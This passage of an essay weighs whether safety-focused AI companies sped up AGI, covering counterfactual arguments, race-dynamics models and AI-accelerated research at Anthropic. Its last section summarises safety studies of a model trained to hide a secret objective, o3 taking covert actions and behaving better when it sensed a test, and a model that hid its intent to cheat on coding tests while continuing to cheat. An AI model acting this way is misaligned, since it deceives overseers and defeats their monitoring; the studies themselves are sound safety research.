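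In that case it makes more sense to ask how much earlier the boom began. Christiano suggested a similar measure during the argument, based on how many dollars of investment moved and how far forward in time. He expected people to notice what language models could do by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the boom and all the progress that depends on it came 15 weeks early, the result would be close to the top of Habryka's range. Some progress would have happened without the boom, so the true figure on this reasoning is lower. A range of one week to four months covers both men's assumptions. The later spending figures do not narrow it much, because they do not show what investors would have done without ChatGPT.

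### Would others have done it anyway?

Conjecture, an AI company founded over concerns about risk, answered Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It rejected the assumption that someone else would soon have done whatever work looked obvious to him. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little market pressure, so good ideas could go unused for years. One example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew of it a few years before it became widely known. After it did, companies trained models to reason this way, which made them considerably more capable.

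Conjecture also argued that small early gains have large effects later, because progress is exponential until a line of research runs out. Early gains do make a large difference to capability at a given later date, but they don't bring AGI forward any more than later gains of the same proportion. In the formula above, a 5% increase brings it forward by the same few weeks whether it comes early or late. An early push has a much larger effect on timing only if it also makes growth faster, for example by attracting money and researchers who would have stayed away. ChatGPT may well have done that, but there is much less reason to think that the 2017 paper on RLHF did so by itself.

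Its remaining objection was that every alignment researcher could excuse a small acceleration in the same way, and the accelerations would add up. If 100 people each brought AGI forward by four days, and their contributions did not overlap, AGI would arrive more than a year sooner. Christiano's "few days" is therefore a poor guide to the combined effect of all the safety-minded researchers who worked on language models.

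Thane Ruthenis, who writes on LessWrong, went further and questioned whether anyone would have replaced OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic at all. He argued that their leaders believed in AGI and had pursued it when it offered little profit, and that no other major organisation had a serious plan for reaching it. If the three companies shut down, he thought, the idea might fade, as startup ideas do when their founders give up. Other businesses would reach AGI eventually, but by a route that might take a few decades longer. He said that this was a strong view and that he held it weakly.

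His argument was more persuasive when he made it than it is in late 2026. Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers now train large general-purpose models, so closing the three original companies would leave many others. His account of the past could still be right. The newcomers followed a path that the original companies had shown to be profitable, and he could say that the founders became replaceable because they succeeded.

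A bigger weakness is that Ruthenis did not think language models would lead to AGI, so he considered it mostly safe for other companies to keep scaling them. Much of his "few decades" depends on that assumption. If scaling language models leads to dangerous capabilities, ordinary technology companies that scaled them would have reached those capabilities much sooner than he supposed.

### Tallinn's investment and Wei Dai's refusal

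Similar questions arise about Anthropic's investors. Tallinn answered critics in the comments on the essay about its founders. He said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without investors like him, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. He believed Anthropic's founders had turned to investors like him to keep venture capital's profit motive from shaping their early strategy. He thought it plausible that having such investors helped them recruit, but he was not sure.

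Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. His fortune grows when AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks his donations are most needed. He accepted as fair one criticism based on functional decision theory, which holds that a person should choose as if also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. If all safety-minded investors assumed that someone else would invest anyway, they might together provide money or approval that nobody else would.

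Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-time contributor to LessWrong, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. When Tallinn cited this as an example of such reasoning, Dai said he had not relied on the theory and suspected that people's decisions are too loosely connected for it to apply. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans and to stay out of activities he believed increased the risk of catastrophe. He also did not want a financial interest to bias what he thought and said about the company.

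Tallinn said that the signal of approval had given him pause too, but that a world in which he had declined to invest did not seem obviously better. He is probably right that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere, given how easily other companies founded by former OpenAI staff have raised it, though he has an obvious interest in believing so. His approval would have been harder to replace, because an ordinary venture capitalist's investment would not have shown worried researchers that one of the best-known funders of AI safety trusted the company. Even if every investor was replaceable, the founders may not have been.

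### A later start on cheaper chips

Some people think the companies' early start may have made the later stages safer by reducing the hardware overhang, the stock of computing power that would allow a sudden jump in capabilities. In the same discussion, one commenter argued that if nobody had founded OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, others would eventually have scaled language models on much cheaper chips, and the leading companies would have cared less about the risks.

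Suppose the same money buys twice as much computing power every two years. A company that began scaling four years later could then buy four times as much with its first billion dollars, and could pass in one step through sizes that OpenAI reached one model at a time. Christiano had made a related argument about spending. He preferred that the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a developer starting from low spending can increase it very quickly. He expected most useful safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, and concluded that the effect cancelled most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

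The essay's author replied that the companies had contributed to better chips, because the race after ChatGPT led Nvidia and its suppliers to invest more in AI hardware and in the capacity to make it. With a later start, chips might therefore have been cheaper than in 2020, but not as cheap as they became after years of heavy AI spending. The commenter accepted that the boom had sped up AI hardware, but still thought that earlier language models meant slower progress at the end. The author did not know how to model this, and neither offered a calculation.

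Conjecture also replied that drawing every available capability out of current models is itself advancing AI, and that each advance risked a catastrophe because nobody could tell beforehand which capabilities were safe with which model. The disagreement depends partly on what alignment research needs. A gradual approach has real value if the research needs access to nearly dangerous systems, but extra years at the beginning are more valuable if it needs theory that researchers could develop without such systems. In either case, the argument from cheaper chips supports starting early and then progressing slowly, and gives little support to a company that starts early and then speeds up near the end.

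### AI that speeds up AI research

By late 2026 the companies' AI was speeding up AI research. The change began with coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs with limited supervision. They affect the pace of AI because so much AI research consists of programming and running experiments. According to the essay on Anthropic's founders, the company's agents were not a major advance on the state of the art when it appeared, but earlier safety researchers would have warned against building systems that write code by themselves.

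In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and still save little time if the slowest steps remained. That same month, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that it had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

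On 5 November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, published a higher estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. They used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

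At 1.9 times the old rate, a year's work yields nearly 23 months of progress, about 11 more than under the earlier trend. The low end of the interval gives 6 extra months and the high end almost 22. These amounts are much larger than anyone claimed for ChatGPT in the argument with Christiano, but they compare Anthropic's progress with its own past, not with what would have happened if Anthropic had not existed. Its rivals also use AI in their research. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress, but METR's study did not cover OpenAI.

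The acceleration is visible mainly in models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the best internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive. People are not very good at estimating their own productivity gains. Even if the staff are right, the pace of progress only about doubled, so other parts of the process must still take time. People also remained in charge of the research, though METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

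Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The measurements also cover well-specified tasks, which are easier to test than choosing a research direction. McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who helped publish the scaling laws in 2020, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions partly by saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

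METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also looks back at what Anthropic said in August, and agrees that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Boston 25 News, METR also thinks the public report understated the acceleration overall.

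Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. On 9 November, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The two judgements are compatible because the second was based on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. September's finding of no sustained doubling is therefore out of date as a description of the company, although Anthropic has not said that any single released model doubled the pace.

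Anthropic has also delayed some of its work. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If that lead was real, Anthropic reached Mythos's capabilities months before any rival. Holding the model back delayed its effect on customers and competitors, but Anthropic had already learned how to build it.

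On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next base model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Six weeks is longer than Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT, but the postponement delays AGI by six weeks only if Anthropic would otherwise have reached AGI first and every rival is at least six weeks behind.

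## Does adding a careful company slow the race or speed it up?

A careful company may set standards that its rivals copy, or it may just be one more competitor. People who expect the first outcome, often called a "race to the top", think a company that tests its models well and still sells them shows that safety is compatible with commercial success, and that critics can then press other companies to do the same. Those who expect the second point out that the company must train models near the frontier to have any such influence, and that each strong model it releases gives rivals a reason to hurry.

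### Samin's case and the replies to it

In his LessWrong post, Mikhail Samin argues against capabilities work at Anthropic, partly because of whom the company recruits. He says dozens of people do this work because they think it is good to have Anthropic at the frontier, although they would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He compares this to OpenAI's earlier years, when its nonprofit structure attracted talented people. He has no strong objection to alignment work at Anthropic.

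If Samin is right about these recruits, the usual defence that someone else would have done the work is weaker for Anthropic than for other companies, because some of the recruits would not have worked on capabilities at all without Anthropic. Dozens of people are a small share of everyone working to make AI more capable, but one researcher at a leading company can have far more effect than the average researcher.

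One person who answered Samin guessed that the world spends $200 billion on capabilities and only $0.1 billion on safety. A company that puts similar effort into both would speed up safety proportionally much more. In the person's example, capabilities spending rises 5% to $210 billion, while alignment spending rises tenfold to $1 billion. With the one-year doubling time used for ChatGPT, the extra capabilities spending would bring AGI forward by nearly four weeks, a small downside for ten times as much alignment research. But the example does not show that Anthropic divides its spending this way, and it leaves out any extra spending by rivals who feel threatened.

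Another participant rejected the exchange even on those terms. They thought money helps alignment research very little, because each insight depends on earlier ones, and 22 years of work had produced no breakthrough that the whole field recognised. They hoped instead that somebody would stop AI research, so they objected to anything that left less time for that.

Samin's first respondent also called Anthropic a "middleman" between investors and researchers. They argued that without Anthropic, the same money would have gone to companies that take fewer precautions and lobby harder against regulation. They also believed Anthropic may have missed the chance to release a chatbot before OpenAI's ChatGPT because it was cautious.

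Another critic suggested that a careful company could deliberately stay a little behind the frontier and compete by making its products pleasant to use. This critic suspected that a model 25% worse would not be much less profitable. They also thought it less than 50% likely that Anthropic has to speed up the race to do its alignment research.

### The first race model

All of these arguments depend on how rivals respond, which economists and philosophers have studied with mathematical models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and still influential one, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with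 a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses

**safety = μ ÷ (e × n)**

or full safety if the result is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. A team suffers from its own poor precautions only if it wins, and it wins less often when there are more teams, so it takes more risks.

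Adding teams to a race does not always make disaster more likely. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams. The effect depends on μ, which measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56% to 72% if μ is 1, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% if μ is 6.

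The teams in this model all have the same attitude to risk, so the results are about adding an ordinary team. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out what happens if the new team is committed to a certain level of safety, but their assumptions imply an answer. These figures are for the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, μ and *e* are 1, and two ordinary teams know what the third has committed to:

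| Third team | Safety level of the two ordinary teams | Third team's chance of winning | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – | 50% |
| Always takes full precautions (1) | 0.48 | 4% | 50% |
| Always keeps safety at 0.75 | 0.44 | 11% | 52% |
| Ordinary | 0.33 | 33% | 67% |

A fully careful team rarely wins, and the small extra pressure it puts on the others cancels out the good it does when it wins. A fairly careful team does slight harm. Adding either is much better than adding a third ordinary team. Whether a careful company helps depends mainly on whether it replaces an ordinary company or joins the existing ones. A careful team that was also more capable than its rivals would win more often and do more good.

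### Gan's model of the takeoff period

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a much more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). It covers the takeoff period, when AI systems do more and more of AI research and progress speeds up. The period starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

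At full speed, a company devotes 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Each company's total computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research only doubles the pace of progress. Partly for that reason, a company that cuts capability research from 50% to 25% of its computing power finishes in about 22 months instead of 18.

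The danger at any moment is a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet:

**hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)**

Here *h* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and *k* × speed is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. *S* is the company's stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an *H* of 1.39 gives 75%.

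A company that slows down has more safety knowledge when it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends longer at that level. Slowing down makes the world safer only if the extra knowledge reduces risk by more than the extra time adds. It does in Gan's main scenario, but if the companies learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add risk.

Companies hurry to win a prize for commercial leadership and to get their money sooner. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against each rival by about 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55% chance of winning instead of 33%. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them, but each counts only its own loss, which is a third of the industry's loss if there are three equal companies. They ignore harm to people outside the companies.

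Gan works out how much safer a month of delay must make things before a racing company accepts it:

**required fall in H = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

*N* is the number of companies, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. *κ* measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three companies, a *κ* of 7.5% a month and a *π* of one half, the result is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, so one more month must lower *H* by about 0.083. If a common rule sets the same research share for everyone, the companies maximise their joint value and waiting doesn't change any company's position in the race, so they accept a month that lowers *H* by only 0.0025.

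| Three companies in Gan's main scenario | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Choose separately, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Follow a common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

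Requiring more safety work reduces the risk less than combining it with a common rule on capability research. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the probability of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The companies would respond by taking computing power from customers and spending the other 75% on capability research. If there were also a common rule on research, the probability would be 4.1%. Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it requires safety audits but sets no speed limit.

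The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend 50% on capability research. Because he built that speed into the model, it can't be evidence that real companies race that fast. But it can show how strong the prize would have to be to explain such a race, and how much a common rule would change if the scenario were right.

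In some scenarios, no strength of contest produces the assumed 50%. This happens if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, or if a year's pause at the start would leave that probability above about 49%, rather than at the 40% the scenario assumes. Companies would still race in these cases. With the contest at its original strength and a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months, they put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows. If the full-speed probability is 25% instead of 75%, some strength of contest does produce the assumed 50%, and a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%, removing 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

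### An extra company or a replacement

In Gan's model, two companies each spend 11% on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. Adding a third company raises the research share to 50% and the probability to 75%, and adding a fourth raises them to 95% and 81%. Gan proves that each company demands more safety in return for a month's delay as others join. This holds if the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of companies, so that each of four companies is a quarter as dangerous as a single one would be. If each company is instead equally dangerous however many there are, companies may do less capability research as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated, from one company to five.

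These added companies are just as reckless as the others. Gan also models a case closer to that of a careful company, in which one of three companies restrains itself and the other two adjust. If it cuts capability research to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint achieves a similar fraction of a smaller reduction.

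Gan compares the restrained company with a third racer. To judge the effect of adding a company, the comparison should be with two racers and no third company:

| Third company | Its research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% | about 56% |
| Almost stops capability research | 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| Strongly restrained | 5% | 44% | 65% |
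| Restrained | 10% | 46% | 68% |
| Ordinary racer | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The first row follows from Gan's equations if each company is as dangerous as it would be in a group of three. His own figure of 53% for two companies is based on each being one and a half times that dangerous, which is why they race less.

A company that almost stops capability research adds only about one percentage point of risk. One that spends 10% on capability research does less than a quarter as much of it as its rivals, but adding that company to the race still raises the risk from 56% to 68%. Replacing an ordinary racer with it lowers the risk from 75% to 68%. The company would need about a 63% chance of replacing a racer, rather than joining as an extra, for the gain to balance the harm. No frontier company is known to keep its spending on capability research as low as 10%, and one closer to 50% would reduce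 the risk less as a replacement and raise it more as an extra.

One suggestion is that a careful company should stay slightly behind. In the model, a company that arrives three months after two level rivals has about a 29% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if it had kept up. A company a year late still has about a 17% chance. A careful company may therefore be able to stay slightly behind without losing much of its chance of winning, but it would then also keep most of the pressure on its rivals.

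Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that more companies mean more risk. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain number, companies race even though each expects to be worse off than if nobody built AGI. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

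According to the same article, if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing in safety, competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan's results are less hopeful. In his model, a little restraint by one company makes rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N* × (*N* − 2) times the rest of a company's value, where *N* is the number of companies. That threshold is 3 times for three companies and 15 times for five. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up. His main scenario has three companies and a prize of exactly 3 times, so rivals do not react to a little restraint, but they do slow down when one company nearly stops.

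Both models require the restraint to be believable. A company that promises to slow down can gain by breaking the promise, and its rivals know this. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. A government could fund such a project without requiring it to win customers, whereas a private company has to keep earning money or attracting investors.

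### When two companies can slow down together

A race may continue only because each company expects the other to race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking companies could slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to increase its capability, at a speed between 0 and 1. Safety improves at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a rate *β* with its rival's.

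The outcome depends on a measure of the danger that the companies would face if they raced for ever, which Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard:

| Effective hazard | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race, and they cannot stay at the safe pace for good |
| Between that value and (1 − g)α | Both may race, or both may keep to the safe pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | They can keep to the safe pace, and racing whatever happens is no longer stable |

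These results apply when companies respond only to the current state of the race. When they can also respond to everything that happened earlier, racing for ever is the only outcome if the companies start level at the edge of safety, the effective hazard is below the first cutoff, and they care little enough about distant profits. Low danger makes it harder to slow down because neither company has much to fear from racing.

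In the middle range, a careful company might make a large difference by changing what its rival expects, but it cannot do so just by slowing down. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader faces a rival that will race whatever happens. The leader would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by keeping to the safe pace until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race. With the same danger and profits, both companies would slow down if each expected the other to respond in kind.

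Secrecy makes this harder because if rivals see a model only when its developer releases it, a company can race in private and build a lead before they react. Suppose safety improves at half the maximum speed of AI development and releases lag six months behind internal progress. A company that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Beyond a certain lag, the temptation to race secretly is too strong unless the danger is very high. An outside evaluator working inside the company could shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh name METR as the kind of organisation that might do this.

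By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that information generally makes a race more dangerous. In their model, each team chooses its precautions once, so a leader that learns a rival is close can respond only by taking fewer precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can watch each other and change course, so information lets them punish a rival that speeds up. Frontier companies make these decisions repeatedly, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. But an outsider who reports a company's progress without verifying that it is holding back may only tell its rivals that they are behind.

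### Copied practices and hurried releases

None of these models has companies learning safety methods from each other. Gan does calculate that if safety research taught every company 25% more, the probability of catastrophe in his model would fall from 75% to 66%, even after the companies sped up in response. A company that shared a method this useful could offset a good part of the risk it added as a competitor, but only if rivals adopted the method and would not have found it soon anyway.

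Published safety frameworks are the clearest case of rivals following a careful company. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. This sequence fits the race to the top, though some of the 11 may have acted because governments or customers wanted such rules. A defender of the frameworks on LessWrong admitted that they vary in detail and in how well companies follow them. The same person noted that rivals also put pressure on Anthropic, citing criticism by Noam Brown of OpenAI that its tests for automated AI research were inadequate.

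Copying can also make companies less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either a safe move worth 1 step or an unsafe move worth 1.5 steps, but unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing the race. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that players facing a higher maximum risk would play more safely, or their prediction that a player's general attitude to risk would matter.

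They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and more likely to switch to the safe move after their opponent had played it. Players who were behind took more risks, while those ahead tended to take fewer. If companies behave similarly, a careful company can encourage caution by example, but if it gets ahead, it may push others to take risks. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers found these patterns only after their predictions failed, and because an unsafe move in the game endangered only the player who made it.

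The race has changed the policy of at least one careful company. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when safety measures fell behind. Its new policy depends on its position in the race. Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). An executive defended the change, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

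A careful company can affect its rivals' standards by releasing a model. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, the safety frameworks of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all allow for how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Suppose one company releases a model that gives some help to people planning cyberattacks. A second company can then say that its similar model adds little danger, and a third can say the same of a slightly stronger one. Each step may look small, but the total risk keeps growing. The first company contributes to this even if it tested its model carefully.

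It is harder to show that a careful company made a rival hurry. Google's alarm at ChatGPT is evidence that one company's product can speed up another company, but ChatGPT came from OpenAI, not Anthropic. Samin's post doesn't name any launch that a rival brought forward because of Anthropic. Evidence of such decisions is usually in internal messages, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that Anthropic didn't speed up its rivals.

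The models also leave out persuasion. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", or slow AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Rivals probably pay more attention to the head of a leading company than to an outside critic. But as Dziuda explained, a rival that agrees AI is dangerous may still race if it expects to suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part. Even if most companies are persuaded, a single holdout may decide the outcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises this possibility mainly for competition between the United States and China, where one careful American company has little influence over the other side.

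## What safety benefits have frontier companies produced that others could not?

Joe Carlsmith defends Anthropic because a frontier company can do some useful things better than others can, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. Such a company can study alignment on the strongest models and publish the results, show people worrying behaviour in those models, and set an example in testing for danger. It can also tell governments what it learns and support good regulation or a pause. Once AI systems can do alignment research, the company could use them for it on a large scale.

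He also gives this technology a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He writes that Anthropic, his new employer, has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He still defends the company because he expects others to build the same technology without it, though he adds that anyone who imagines a world without Anthropic should also imagine what its staff would be doing in that world.

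Much of the good Carlsmith hopes for depends on research that nobody has done yet. He sums up the best plan he knows for aligning superintelligence as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that developers can do it without large scientific advances. Otherwise they would need weaker AI systems to make those advances quickly, while people found the work harder and harder to check. He says the plan is nowhere near good enough. His job was to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, and he has some sympathy for the objection that the main danger comes from AI that disobeys such a document, however well written.

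### Karnofsky's three ways to reduce risk

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, made a similar case to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview recorded that July. He described three ways in which a competitive frontier company can reduce risk:

- It can develop safety measures and make them cheap enough for rivals to adopt without falling behind.
- It can attract recruits through a reputation for responsibility, which pushes rivals to compete on safety and perhaps to invent measures of their own.
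- It can tell the world how its models behave in tests and in use, which is helpful whatever rivals do.

Karnofsky's example of cheap measures comes from farm animal welfare. Open Philanthropy, which he used to run, funded campaigns that asked grocers and fast food chains to buy only cage-free eggs. The companies agreed quickly because the change was affordable and the protests were bad publicity. Karnofsky thought about half of the pledges had been kept, maybe more, and considered the campaigns Open Philanthropy's most successful programme.

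The example is better evidence for the value of cheap safety measures than for the value of careful companies, because outside campaigners won the cage-free pledges without an egg producer setting an example. In AI, though, working out which measures to ask for may require access to the strongest models. Partial success may also be worth less in AI. Freeing half the hens from cages achieves half the benefit, but one badly aligned system at a company that ignored the measures might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky answers that the side with 90% of the resources usually wins, and that responsible companies could use their own AI to detect and counter a rogue one. He also told Wiblin that he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy.

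Karnofsky says that too many AI companies do not believe in the risks and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, so he rejects the idea that they all want to slow down and race only because the others do. If everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly. He would welcome the slowdown itself, but thinks that achieving it this way would do more harm than good. This is a partial concession to Samin, because it implies that safety-minded staff speed AI up a little. Karnofsky stressed that his job and his marriage mean he is not neutral. He had once been unsure whether a company could stay competitive and still put safety first, but came to believe that Anthropic was doing so, though he added that "this may not last".

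### Four results from company teams

Company researchers published four results in 2025 that show how much difference access to a frontier model makes.

In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and challenged other researchers to find it. The goal was to give answers that would score highly with the reward model, which rates answers during training, even when users would not want those answers. Marks and colleagues also trained the model not to admit this. Three of the four teams that investigated found the goal, using methods that included searching the training data and studying what happens inside the model (interpretability). The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

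Most outsiders who study a commercial model are in the fourth team's position. That team's failure suggests that conversation alone may not reveal a hidden goal, though one failure is weak evidence. Outsiders could still have invented the tools without Anthropic and run the whole experiment on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. They did need Anthropic's help to try the tools on Claude.

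Interpretability has a similar history. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached some of its answers. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, they often found possible rhyme words represented inside it before it began the second line. If they suppressed one of those words or inserted another, the model wrote a different line. This showed that a model can plan ahead even though it produces one word at a time, which matters for detecting a plan before the model acts on it. The method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

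Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this on Claude. But the method builds on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Cunningham and colleagues, working independently of Anthropic, published their work applying them to small open models in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic published a similar result. Anthropic therefore deserves credit mainly for applying the idea to much larger models.

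A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, depended more on access. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tried to stop OpenAI's model o3 from taking covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. They trained it to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it did. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does not think it is being tested.

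Outsiders could not have done that study alone, because it involved retraining o3 and reading its private reasoning. Apollo's part in it shows that the researchers don't have to be employees if the company gives them access.

The fourth result comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, in which Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to read a stronger one's reasoning while it trained on programming tasks. The monitor caught the stronger model cheating, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. When the team penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model eventually stopped writing about cheating but continued to do it. The result led to advice that any developer can follow, which is to monitor a model's reasoning for signs of cheating without penalising what it reveals.

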